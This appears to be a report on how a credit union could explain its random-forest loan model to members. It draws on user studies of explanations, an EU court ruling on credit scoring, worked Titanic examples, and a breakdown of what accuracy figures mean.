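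The interactive versions look much better than the static ones, but people also spent longer on them. With each version, people got roughly 0.4 to 0.5 more answers right per extra minute than with the list of facts. Interaction may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to spend more time with the model, which would still be a good reason to use it. The measured time included the quiz, and participants seem to have had the tool available during it. If so, someone with an interactive version could have typed in a case and copied the result, which takes less understanding than the score suggests.

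The static rows are the relevant ones for a page that people only read, and their results are discouraging. Even with the chart, people who had unlimited time and earned money for right answers got only half the questions right. The chart's advantage may not carry over to the credit union, either. Cheng and colleagues' model added up weighted facts, so a picture of its inner workings also showed which facts mattered. The sentence "500 trees vote" is white-box too, but it doesn't mention missed payments or debts. A writer who wants the benefit that Cheng and colleagues measured should probably add the black-box sentences to the white-box ones, since only the black-box sentences name the facts that count.

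### What newcomers find hard

A writer also needs to know where beginners get stuck. Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *What are they not telling me?*, gave 20 volunteers a take-home tutorial on four methods of machine learning, including decision trees and random forests, and then interviewed them for about an hour each. The tutorial used measurements of 150 iris flowers to predict their species, and took most people two hours or more. The volunteers were not typical lay readers, since nine had a PhD, several worked with data, and all took part unpaid because they wanted to learn the subject.

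Most participants found the decision tree the easiest method because it resembled what they would do themselves. Early in the tutorial they had looked at a scatter plot of petal sizes and made up their own rules for separating the species, and some later recognised those rules in the tree. Random forests were much harder, and eight of the 20 struggled in the interview to explain how one works, even though a forest consists of the trees they had just understood. The tutorial could show them a drawing of a single tree, but for a forest it could show only a map of the results.

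Before the interview, participants wrote down why a forest tends to do better than a single tree. Six gave the standard reason, that a forest averages many trees. Four wrongly thought a forest had more data to work with, when all the trees draw on the same records. A member who reads "500 trees, built from 10,000 past loans" could easily make the same mistake and imagine 500 separate sets of records.

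The most common difficulty was more basic. Thirteen participants had trouble saying what a model or an algorithm is, or what counts as machine learning. One thought that a machine-learning system would notice when it wasn't working and change itself. Another assumed that such systems outperform people, and others saw them as a way to avoid human bias. On the loan page, one sentence could correct the first belief: "The model doesn't learn from your application, and it stays the same until we retrain it." The other two are harder to correct without test results.

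Even these volunteers needed hours, so the credit union can't expect to teach the method in a hundred words. But it can use the order that worked in the tutorial and describe one tree before mentioning 500.

### Many advisers voting

Writers often use an analogy to get around this difficulty. They usually compare a random forest to a panel of advisers who each give an opinion and then vote. Readers already know how a vote works and that one eccentric adviser rarely changes the outcome, so they grasp the basic procedure almost at once.

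Comparing a model to an adviser also brings in other things that people know about advisers. Readers can't tell which of these apply to the model, and they reason from all of them. In 1983, the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner found that analogies for electricity helped people with some problems and misled them on others. People who pictured current as flowing water reasoned better about batteries than about resistors, while those who pictured a crowd moving through gates did the reverse.

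Comparing the trees to advisers is most misleading when it suggests that they make mistakes independently. Suppose 500 advisers each get 60% of cases right and make their mistakes independently. On average 300 of them will be right about a case, typically give or take about 11, so a majority would be wrong less than once in 100,000 cases. But in the credit union's test the forest was wrong on 20 in 100 applications, because its trees learned from the same records and tend to make the same mistakes.

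Statisticians have a formula for how much averaging helps. If each tree's output has variance σ² (a measure of how much it would change with a different random draw of the data) and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, the 500 trees together still have about 30% of the variance of a single tree, and so would 5,000. The trees choose from randomly selected inputs because this lowers the correlation. The formula covers only errors that come from random variation. If one branch lent carelessly for years, every tree learns from those records, and adding trees won't remove the resulting error, even if the trees are uncorrelated.

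Unlike trees, advisers also have experience outside the case, can notice that something is odd, and can give reasons when asked. A reader who thinks of the trees as advisers may suppose that 310 votes for "default" means 310 separate judges looked at the applicant and had doubts.

A less flattering analogy would be more accurate. The credit union could ask readers to imagine 500 clerks who have never met a borrower. Each clerk takes a random handful of files from the same cabinet, writes a checklist from them, and applies it to every new application. Readers who picture this will expect an error in the files to turn up in many of the checklists. But a real clerk might query an income with an extra zero, so the analogy needs a sentence after it to explain this limit: "Unlike clerks, the trees can't spot a typing error, so please check your details."

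### Words or charts

A chart might seem the obvious way to shorten a description. In one experiment, researchers showed 280 people recruited online the predictions of a model that estimated either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's risk of obesity. Some participants got no explanation. Others got one of three kinds of local explanation, as a chart or as a bulleted list:

- how much each fact contributed to the prediction
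- a rule, such as "a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26 and no exercise lead to 'obese' with 90% confidence"
- a counterfactual, the change in the facts that would have led to a different prediction.

Participants then had to pick the facts the model had used from a list of all the facts about the person. The kind of explanation mattered more than whether it came in words or pictures. In the obesity cases, people who saw rules did best, and typically nine in ten of the facts they picked were ones the explanation had named. With counterfactuals the figure was about three in ten, no better than with no explanation. That comparison is slightly unfair to counterfactuals, which name only the facts that would have to change. Participants who rightly suspected that the model used other facts lost marks for including them.

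Readers found slightly more of the relevant facts in text than in charts when the explanation was a rule or a list of contributions, but charts worked better for counterfactuals. Both results appeared only in the obesity cases. Charts also made people more confident in their answers about those cases, but trust questionnaire scores were about the same for both formats. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how well they picked out the facts. With 20 people in each version, the experiment can't settle which format is better in general.

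In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) also compared charts with text, using a tool that estimates cancer risk. They tested members of the public and people with medical training. Both groups tended to prefer the text and felt they understood it better, but there was no evidence that it improved their answers to comprehension questions. The two experiments had conflicting results on which format makes people feel surer, and neither shows that either format reliably improves understanding.

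The credit union can therefore choose between words and a chart on practical grounds. Words are better for describing the many conditions in a forest. "Debts count mainly when you've also missed a payment" is a short sentence, whereas a bar chart of the five inputs would show separate bars for debts and missed payments and lose the connection. If the page includes a chart, it needs text beside it, because such text made readers feel they understood more in Truss and colleagues' experiment.

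### When a text is too easy

One drawback of an easy description is that it can make lay readers surer of their own judgement on the subject. Psychologists who study science communication call this the "easiness effect". In experiments by Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues, lay readers read about scientific claims, mostly medical ones, in either an easy version or one written for experts. Those who read the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in deciding about them, and thought less about how much they depended on experts.

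Some of that confidence is deserved. Readers who can't follow an expert article shouldn't feel sure about it, and the easy text may have taught them something. But a popular article is easy largely because its writer has left out the complications, and readers can't see what is missing. Nobody in these experiments was reading about a machine-learning model, so the effect on the loan page is a guess. Xuan and colleagues did find something similar, though, in that participants over-interpreted the explanations they rated easiest the most.

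A member who reads three clear sentences about trees on the loan page may wrongly conclude that they can judge whether the forest is right about a friend. To show how complicated the model is, it's better to add one complication in plain words than to make the sentences harder. For example, the page could say, "Two applicants with the same number of missed payments can get different results, because the model also uses combinations of their other facts."

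Readers may also distrust a text because it is easy. One of Cinca and colleagues' volunteers praised the tutorial's clarity, then called it "almost too easy" and wondered what it had left out. Writers can address this suspicion better by linking to the fuller account than by reassuring readers.

### Vague descriptions

Vague text is also easy to read, but people dislike it. In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area about the short notes that websites attach to ads under labels such as "Why am I seeing this ad?". Participants viewed ads on their own phones and computers, so the notes concerned them personally. Only five had known that such notes existed.

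Many notes attributed the advertisement to the user's "interests" or browsing, without saying which interests or which sites. Twenty of the 32 participants found this wording confusing, and 22 preferred notes that named specific information, such as a website they had visited, their age range and their location. Six thought the advertisers were being vague on purpose and trusted them less for it. Seven found the vague notes creepy, which led some of them to suspect that the company was reading their email or listening to their calls.

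People did not want every detail, either. They were satisfied with a note that gave an interest in personal finance, an age range and a location, although it didn't list the pages that had led the advertiser to infer the interest. When participants wrote their own notes, some left out facts they knew the advertiser had used, such as income, because they didn't want to be reminded of them. Four found it creepy when a note named the exact products they had looked at.

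The most important finding here is that participants disliked notes describing how advertising works for everyone, even when they learned something new, because they had asked about one advertisement. An explanation page is also a general account, so a refused applicant who clicks "Why did this happen?" and finds a description of 500 trees will probably feel the same irritation. The link should therefore have a label such as "How our model works", and the reasons for the refusal should be in the applicant's letter.

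Loans matter more than advertisements, and an applicant may accept more detail about their debts than a shopper wants about shoes. Still, "We use a range of information to assess your application" is the same kind of sentence as the notes that confused 20 of 32 people, and a list of the five inputs takes no longer to read.

### What the law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian credit-check case, the EU's highest court had to decide how much detail was enough. The administrative court in Vienna had sent it questions in February 2022. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that the Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive, among other things, the data behind the score and the mathematical formula.

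The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that providing the algorithm alone is not enough, and according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, neither is a detailed account of every step in the decision. So even a complete white-box description, with every question in all 500 trees written out in plain English, would not satisfy the law.

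The judgment, as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, concerns the procedure "actually applied". A lender therefore can't substitute a simpler formula that imitates its real model, even if that formula might be easier to explain, because the customer would then understand a procedure that wasn't used on them. The vague sentence about "a range of information" also fails, because a customer can't learn from it which of their data the company used or how.

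An adequate text for one applicant might read: "We used your income, your debts, your two missed payments, the size of the loan and the branch where you applied. Our 500 decision trees vote on each application. In your case 310 voted 'default', so a loan officer reviewed it. Without the missed payments, 180 would have voted 'default'." This text is part white-box and part black-box. Its last sentence follows the Court's suggestion to show the effect of different data. No court has approved this wording, and a judge might want to know more about how the applicant's income and debts affected the votes.

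It is less clear whether the right applies to the credit union. The right covers automated decisions, and here a loan officer makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. If the credit union's officers almost always approve unflagged applications and refuse flagged ones, their decisions may count as automated too. It would be prudent to write every letter as if the right applied.

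### When a true description explains almost nothing

Suppose the credit union adds a chat assistant to its website. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. The usual one-line description of such a model is "It predicts the next word."

A white-box description explains the steps a model takes to produce its output. An accurate one for a language model is that the program splits the conversation into words and pieces of words, then calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. After "Your application is under", it might give "review" a probability of 90% and "consideration" 6%. It picks one piece, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

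But the description gives readers almost no help in anticipating what the assistant will do. If a member asks whether they can pause their repayments for a month, the assistant might state the credit union's rule correctly, invent a rule, suggest calling an officer, or refuse to answer. All of these replies are series of predicted words, so someone who knows only that the program predicts words can't rule any of them out. The description covers the form of the output but not how the program arrives at the probabilities. Similarly, nobody could judge how well a chess program plays from knowing only that it outputs its next move. By contrast, a reader who knows that the trees in the forest vote can at least work out that one strange tree won't change most results.

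Some readers fill the gap by deciding that a program that predicts words can't do anything harder than the suggestions on a phone keyboard. Others take "predicts" to mean that the reply is the most common answer on the internet. That is also wrong, because after the first round of training developers usually train the program further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which changes the words it is likely to choose. Neither conclusion follows from the sentence, but the credit union would be responsible for both because its wording encouraged them.

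The sentence does contain one useful warning, that a fluent answer can be false because nothing in the loop of predicting and adding words checks it against the credit union's records. If the developers have connected the assistant to those records, that connection is what the page should explain. A good white-box description of the assistant would cover the system around the language model: which documents it can search, whether it can see a member's account, whether it can change a payment date, and whether an employee reads the conversations.

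The rest has to come from a black-box description based on testing. The credit union could put 200 real questions from members to the assistant and publish the results, for example, "It answered 186 correctly. Most of its mistakes were about fees for early repayment, so please check those with us." The assistant is harder to test well than the loan model, which gets the same five facts about everyone. Members can type anything, and a small change of wording can produce a different answer, so a score on 200 questions is weaker evidence about the next one. The supplier may also replace the language model without much notice, so the credit union has to date the published figure and repeat the test after every change.

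## Worked examples on familiar data

The credit union's page describes the trees as asking questions and then voting. An example lets readers follow this process for a particular case. "Example" can mean three different things, each of which gives readers different information.

| Kind of example | What it is | On the credit union's page |
|---|---|---|
| Method example | The model's procedure, carried out on well-known data from another subject | *Titanic* passengers go through three small trees |
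| Sample case | A case from the model's own data, with its outcome | A past loan, and whether the borrower repaid |
| What-if case | A case shown again with something changed | The same application without its two missed payments |

### The *Titanic* passengers, step by step

The Titanic passenger list that most courses use covers 891 people, of whom 342 survived and 549 died. Predicting "died" for everyone would be right 62% of the time, so a decision tree is useful only if it is right more often than that.

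The learning procedure chooses the question that best separates survivors from the dead. A common way to score a question, the Gini measure, is based on how often random guesses would be wrong. Suppose a group has *s* survivors and *d* deaths, and someone guesses each passenger's fate by drawing lots, with "survived" and "died" in the same proportions as in the group. On average, 2*sd*/(*s* + *d*) of the guesses will be wrong. For the whole list, this is 2 × 342 × 549 ÷ 891, or about 421. A good question splits the list into groups with fewer expected wrong guesses in total.

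| Group | Survived | Died | Expected wrong guesses | Tree's prediction | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314 women | 233 (74%) | 81 | 120 | Survived | 233 |
| 577 men | 109 (19%) | 468 | 177 | Died | 468 |
| Both | 342 | 549 | 297 | | 701 (79%) |

*Decision Tree*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives scores for questions a tree could ask to predict which Titanic passengers survived. Asking about sex lowers the expected number of wrong guesses by 124, while asking whether a passenger travelled in third class lowers it by 44, so the procedure picks sex over third class. A tree that stops there predicts that women survive and men do not, which is right for 701 of the 891 passengers. *The Simplest Decision Tree for Titanic*, an online tutorial, also reports that the rule was right for 76.6% of 418 other passengers.

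To grow the tree, the procedure repeats the search inside each group. The tree in *Decision Tree* begins with a slightly better question than sex, which is whether the passenger's title was "Mr" or a rank or profession such as "Captain". This puts boys in the same group as most women and girls, and 254 of these 352 passengers survived. The tree then splits this group by class. In first and second class, 171 of the 180 women and children survived (95%), compared with 83 of 172 in third class (48%). Since slightly more than half of the third-class group died, the tree now predicts "died" for all 172, including the 83 who lived. This raises the number of correct predictions by only six, from 705 to 711.

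The software then splits the third-class group by fare. Of the 44 whose ticket cost more than £23.35, only 4 survived, compared with 79 of the 128 with cheaper tickets. The tree's score rises to 741, or 83%. Anyone who assumed that richer passengers did better would have predicted the opposite. The likely reason is that the list gives the price of a whole ticket, so a high fare in third class usually meant a large family travelling together. The tree contains only the cut-off, not the reason. The credit union's trees may well contain odd rules like this too, and readers won't be able to work out by common sense whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction.

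A question about age would bring the score to 746. But the chapter also reports a test in which the software repeatedly built trees from part of the list and tried them on the rest. In that test, the tree with the age question made 157 errors, compared with 150 for the tree without it. That difference could be chance, but it illustrates why trees have to stop growing. The procedure can nearly always find another question that fits the listed passengers slightly better, and after a while the new questions describe only those passengers.

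The credit union's page can be much simpler than this, showing just three trees that vote. The sex tree predicts that women survived. The class tree predicts that everyone outside third class survived. The sex-and-age tree agrees with the sex tree, except that it predicts survival for boys under nine and a half. *Decision trees* (2013), a review article, supports that exception with figures from the full list of 1,309 passengers, where 58% of the 43 boys that young survived, compared with 17% of the other 800 males.

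| Passenger | Sex tree | Class tree | Sex-and-age tree | Vote | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laina Heikkinen, 26, third class | Survived | Died | Survived | Survived, 2–1 | Survived |
| Charles Williams, second class, age unknown | Died | Survived | Died | Died, 2–1 | Survived |

Both passengers were real people. The list has no age for Mr Williams, so the sex-and-age tree puts him with the adults. The vote is wrong about him, and he is worth including for that reason, because a page with only one, successful example suggests that the method always works.

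Readers can see another defect in this small forest. Two of its trees make the same prediction for everyone except young boys, so the class tree can't change the result for anybody else. Three trees that use nearly the same questions are hardly better than one. The credit union's forest reduces this problem by choosing inputs at random, which forces some trees to start with a less obvious question.

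### What readers can carry over to the loan model

Psychologists have mostly studied worked examples in teaching. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students took much less time to study solved examples than to solve the problems themselves. Students who studied the examples later solved problems faster and with fewer errors, but only when the problems had the same structure as the examples. The loan model has the same structure as the small *Titanic* forest, so a reader who has followed Laina Heikkinen through three trees should be able to imagine an application going through 500. The *Titanic* example is unlikely to help with a different kind of question, such as whether a share of votes is a probability.

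Readers may also fail to connect the example with the loan model. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. About 10% found the answer, to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Other people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. Only about 30% of them solved the puzzle unprompted, but about 75% did once the researchers told them to use the story. Readers who see a shipwreck example on a lender's website need a similar prompt. The page could say, "Our loan model works the same way, with applications instead of passengers, and 'repay' or 'default' instead of 'survived' or 'died'."

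The page also has to state what does not carry over, starting with the accuracy. The sex rule is right for 79% of the passengers, and the credit union's forest was right for 80 of the 100 past applications in its test. The similarity is a coincidence, but a reader could easily confuse the two figures or take them for a general property of trees. They aren't comparable, because always predicting the more common outcome would be right for 62% of the passengers but 92% of the credit union's 10,000 past loans, of which only 790 ended in default. On an ordinary batch of loans, 80 out of 100 would be a poor score. It is respectable only if the credit union deliberately included many more defaults in its test than usual, and in that case the page should mention this.

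Scores on the *Titanic* data are also easier to rely on, because the 418 extra passengers were on the same ship on the same night as the 891. Next year's borrowers may face higher interest rates or unemployment than those in the credit union's records.

The example's inputs also differ from the loan model's. The *Titanic* trees use sex, which lenders in the European Union and the United States may not use to decide who gets a loan. Readers might still conclude that the loan model uses it, just as Kulesza and colleagues' participants assumed that a song recommender used information it didn't have. A sentence such as "The loan model does not use your sex or age" should therefore appear right beside the example. An example about lending would make this confusion worse. *Decision Tree* also includes a loan tree that first checks whether the applicant is over 40, and on a lender's page members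 would probably take that for the lender's own rule.

The *Titanic* example also doesn't raise the same questions of fairness. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, notes that the survival figures reflect the policy of "women and children first" and its partial failure in third class. The trees learned from the results of people's decisions, but their predictions don't affect anyone alive today. The credit union's trees also learned from people's decisions, including the careless lending at one branch, and their votes affect people who are applying now. The *Titanic* example can show a reader how a past policy gets into a model, but not whether the loan model's use of the branch is acceptable.

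Examples stop helping people who already know the method. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but that this advantage disappeared and then reversed as they gained experience. A loan officer who has worked with the forest for a year gets nothing from the passenger example and shouldn't have to scroll past it to reach the test results. The example can go in a panel labelled "See how it works on the *Titanic*", because readers know whether they want one. Beginners may also benefit less here than in a classroom, because students and apprentices were trying to learn a skill, whereas most readers of the page want to know about a loan.

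### Sample cases from the model's own data

Sample cases, unlike a method example, contain information about what the loan model has learned. The credit union could show a loan officer a few past loans with similar facts beside each flagged application, along with whether the borrowers repaid.

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a program tries to recognise it. Normative examples were typical drawings of the object the user meant to draw, while comparative examples were similar-looking drawings of other things. When the program failed, users who saw normative examples felt that they understood it better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve opinions, possibly because they exposed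 the program's limits. If so, they were more informative than the normative examples, though less flattering to the program. A lender that chose the sample cases its officers liked best would show them borrowers who fit the prediction and leave out similar borrowers who didn't.

Sample cases can improve decisions as well as opinions. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked 33 employees of an American national laboratory to play assistant botanists. Seventeen had no background in data analysis or machine learning. A program that was right 71% of the time suggested the species of a leaf, and participants decided whether to follow the suggestion. In most versions they also saw leaves from the program's training data, some of the suggested species and some of others. With these sample leaves, people made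 more correct decisions about whether to follow the program, and in particular they followed fewer wrong suggestions.

Participants made good decisions much more often when the sample leaves were shown as photographs than as charts of 14 measurements, a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations. The arrangement of the photographs on the screen made little difference. Anyone can see that two leaves look alike, but a past loan is a row of figures, like the chart, and an officer can't tell at a glance whether two rows are alike in the ways that matter. Participants also learned after every leaf whether the program had been right, so they could work out what a suspicious set of examples looked like, whereas a loan officer waits months or years for that feedback.

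*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also found that examples led to better decisions than lists of the facts behind a prediction. The lists increased over-reliance on the AI and didn't improve decisions. Examples helped people working with the AI to outperform both the AI alone and people working alone.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sample cases help people foresee a model's mistakes. In the study, 149 people recruited online guessed whether a program would label each of 60 photographs as being about baseball. The program labeled 14 of the 20 photographs in each round correctly. From the second round on, one group also saw the four photographs that the program treated as most similar to the one they were judging.

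| Correct predictions of the program's answer (of 20) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Four similar photographs added from round 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The similar photographs helped, but someone who always predicted that the program would be right would have scored 14. People with sample cases barely beat that score in the last round, and people without them never reached it. The similar photographs improved predictions when most of them matched the program's answer and made predictions worse when they didn't.

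They also affected how people saw the photographs. The group without them correctly recognised about 98% of the baseball and non-baseball pictures throughout. The other group's accuracy fell from 99% in the first round to 92% and 93% in the next two. For one picture, only 56% of that group were right, compared with 99% of those who saw it alone. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found a related effect in two experiments with 349 people, who judged a program's mistakes to be more correct when similar cases from its data were shown beside the mistakes.

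This is a serious drawback for the loan officer, because a sound application can look doubtful next to four defaults. The credit union could ask officers to write down their own view before they open the sample cases. It could also replace the cases with a count, such as "Of the 50 most similar past loans, 14 ended in default", which doesn't depend on which four the software picks.

### Examples shown in advance

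Most of these experiments show sample cases next to a prediction, but people read an explanation page at another time, often before they have a decision to think about.

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, came close to this situation. They had 80 students play patients who consulted an invented diagnosis program over six simulated weeks. The program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms, and later changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. Some students began with a tutorial on how the program worked, which included one example where the first diagnosis was right and one where the program had to correct itself. Others got a weekly chart and short text on how likely each disease was, and the rest got no explanation.

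The tutorial did not improve students' satisfaction or trust during the six weeks, although it had prepared them for this kind of mistake. The weekly explanations helped, mainly when the diagnosis changed. But at the end, students who had seen the tutorial agreed more strongly than those given no explanation that the program worked by systematic elimination and that they understood why it had changed its diagnosis. The two groups' answers to two other statements about understanding did not differ. The paper also says that the tutorial improved perceived understanding more than the weekly explanations did, but its statistical comparisons show no difference between them. Nobody took a quiz, so it is unclear whether the students understood the program or only felt that they did.

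In a second experiment with 113 students, Alam and Mueller added past cases to the weekly explanations. The cases raised most ratings above those for written reasons alone, but only in the weeks when the program was visibly performing badly. The loan page will probably have the same limits. Reading about the *Titanic* in January may help a member make sense of a refusal in June, but it won't make the refusal less annoying, which is the job of the letter about the member's own application.

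In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) ran a more demanding test of whether people could learn a model's patterns well enough to use them alone. Their model was 86% accurate at telling genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. In the first experiment, 480 people got written guidelines, ten sample reviews with the most telling words highlighted, both, or no tutorial. They then judged 20 new reviews without help. Those who had a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than those who had none. Sample reviews that an algorithm had selected to cover the model's patterns worked no better than ten random ones. Even so, 74% of those who had a tutorial called it useful, rising to 90% among those who got both guidelines and examples.

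Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why the gain was so small. Seven of the 12 who saw sample reviews memorised words, such as "Chicago", that the model associated with fakes. All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. "Chicago" was associated with fakes because people imagining a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Without knowing this, someone who has memorised the word can't see that it proves nothing in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago.

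People did better when they had help while making each decision. When Lai and colleagues highlighted the telling words in the new reviews, with one colour for fake and another for genuine, accuracy rose to about 70%. In a further experiment, examples and highlights from a simple model helped people more than those from a complicated one, even though the complicated model was more accurate (91%). Explanations from a forest of 500 trees may therefore help people less than those from a simpler model.

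Readers of the loan page don't have to predict defaults by themselves, so they may still learn something about the model despite the 60% score. But the memorised words suggest a risk in putting sample cases on a public page. If the credit union prints three invented but typical applications that the model flags, and two are for car loans, some members will conclude that the model counts car loans against applicants. Each case needs a sentence on which facts led to the flag and, where the credit union knows it, why those facts are linked to default.

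### What-if cases

A what-if case shows how the output changes with the inputs. If Laina Heikkinen had travelled in first class, all three small trees would have voted "survived". If she had been a man of the same age in third class, all three would have voted "died". The trees' votes can't prove what would have happened to her on the night of the sinking.

Explanation software usually produces one what-if case, or counterfactual, for each prediction, but a newer approach gives a range. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment, debt repayments take 45% of their income, and the credit union uses only the single tree from the start of this report. A point explanation would be, "If repayments took 38% of your income, the prediction would be 'repay'." An interval explanation would be, "If repayments took between 30% and 40% of your income, the prediction would be 'repay'." With the range, the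 applicant can see that repayments don't have to be exactly 38% of their income.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (April 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 236 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a random forest that used ten facts about each house. One group saw only the forest's estimate, and a second also saw how much each fact had contributed to it. The other two groups saw what would have to change for the forest to value the house at 50,000 less, one as single figures and the other as ranges.

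Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the forest's price and the explanation. For each of the next 20 houses, they guessed both the true price and the forest's before seeing the right answers and their group's explanation, if it had one. Finally, they chose between their own estimate and the forest's for 30 houses. Choosing well improved their chance of winning a gift card.

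| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimating prices with help | Ranges beat no explanation; single figures and contributions did not reliably do so |
| Predicting the forest's price | No explanation helped |
| Choosing the forest or oneself | People who saw ranges chose the forest more often than those with no explanation |

The paper's results are too weak to support its conclusion that ranges are clearly superior. No kind of explanation differed significantly from any other. Ranges passed the usual threshold for a reliable improvement over no explanation and single figures narrowly missed it, but that isn't evidence that ranges are better than single figures. In the final task, the advantage of ranges also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

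The middle task matters most for an explanation page because it tested whether people could predict the forest's price before seeing it. People in the what-if groups had already worked through 20 houses with explanations and got another explanation after each guess, yet they predicted the prices no better than people who never saw an explanation. What-if explanations seem to help people with individual cases but not with understanding the model as a whole. They therefore suit the credit union's letters better than its page.

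Following the forest more often was mostly sensible in this experiment, since people made larger errors on their own. But the researchers didn't vary how accurate the forest was, so they can't tell whether ranges would also lead people to follow a bad model. They say a future experiment should test this.

The software also needs limits on what it may change. In the house experiment, the researchers kept the postcode fixed and ruled out construction dates in the future. The credit union would likewise have to keep fixed any facts that applicants can't alter, such as last year's missed payments. "Without the missed payments, 180 trees would have voted 'default'" helps an applicant check whether the payments were really late, but it isn't advice. If the letter offers advice, it should use something the applicant can change, such as the size of the loan.

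What-if cases and sample cases can also be combined. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues designed a screen that shows the cases most similar to a heart recording and lets the user edit the recording to see how the output changes. A loan officer with such a screen could correct a suspicious income figure, watch the votes change, and check whether past borrowers with the corrected income had repaid. On a public page, the credit union could offer the same screen with an invented applicant. The page should explain that fewer "default" votes mean only that the model would respond differently, because readers will otherwise assume that any change that lowers the votes makes a loan safer.

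## Stated advantages and disadvantages

After the description and the *Titanic* example, the credit union's page lists what the model does well and badly. Lists like this usually mix statements about the method, which would be true of any random forest, with test results for this particular forest and warnings about cases where nobody should rely on it.

| Statement about | On the credit union's page | What a lay reader can do with it |
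|---|---|---|
| The method | "A random forest can handle many inputs, but it is hard to inspect" | Almost nothing |
| This model's performance | "Borrowers repaid half of the loans that the model flagged in our test" | A loan officer can decide how much weight to give a flag, and a flagged applicant learns that it may well be wrong |
| Where not to use it | "We don't use the model for business loans, because our records contain none" | Someone who applies for a business loan and gets flagged can object |

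Statements about a method's advantages and disadvantages come from textbooks, where they help developers choose between methods, but loan applicants don't have that choice. "Can handle many inputs" may mislead applicants because it sounds like a reason to believe the result, and a random forest with many inputs can still predict badly. "Hard to inspect" becomes useful only if the page adds the consequence, such as "Nobody can trace every reason for a flag, so a loan officer checks each flagged application by hand."

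Statements about where not to use the model are the easiest to act on, if readers can tell whether they apply. "The model may be less reliable for people unlike those in its training data" is true of every trained model, and a loan applicant can't know whether it covers them. "Only 40 of our 10,000 records come from self-employed borrowers" describes the same problem, but a self-employed applicant will see at once that it applies to them. Performance figures can help loan officers and applicants, but they are easy to misread.

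### What 90% accuracy means

The credit union's earlier test used only 100 applications, too few for a figure it wants to publish. It now runs the forest on 2,000 more recent loans that it kept out of the training data. Of these, 200 defaulted. The forest flags 240 loans, and 120 of those defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 1,680 | 1,760 |
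| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Data scientists call this table a confusion matrix. The forest correctly flagged 120 defaults and correctly left 1,680 repaid loans unflagged, so its accuracy is 1,800 ÷ 2,000, or 90%. A program that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate, because 1,800 of the loans were repaid. An accuracy figure means little to readers who don't know this baseline.

The forest is still useful, because accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, although some mistakes matter more to lenders. Compared with flagging nobody, it finds 120 defaults but wrongly flags 120 good payers. Suppose an officer's review costs £60 and a default costs £3,000. Reviewing all 240 flags costs £14,400, which the credit union recovers if officers prevent five defaults. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 120 good payers, some of whom a cautious officer will refuse.

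Three other figures describe the model better than accuracy does, and each divides by a different group:

- Defaults caught: 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
- Good payers wrongly flagged: 120 ÷ 1,800 = 6.7%, or one in 15
- Flags that were right: 120 ÷ 240 = 50%

An applicant who has just been flagged needs the last one, since it starts from the group they are in.

### Three wordings of the same result

| Wording | What it suggests |
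|---|---|
| "Our model is 90% accurate." | Nine out of ten flags are right |
| "The model catches 60% of defaults and wrongly flags only 7% of good payers." | A flagged applicant will almost certainly default, since the model so rarely flags good payers |
| "We tested the model on 2,000 loans, and it flagged 240. Borrowers defaulted on 120 of those and repaid the other 120. The model missed 80 defaults." | A flag is a reason to look more closely |

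All three are true, but the first two give a flagged applicant the wrong idea. The second is more detailed than the first and may be more misleading, because readers easily confuse the share of good payers who get flagged (7%) with the share of flagged people who are good payers (50%). They differ because there are nine good payers for every defaulter, so 7% of the good payers is about as many people as 60% of the defaulters.

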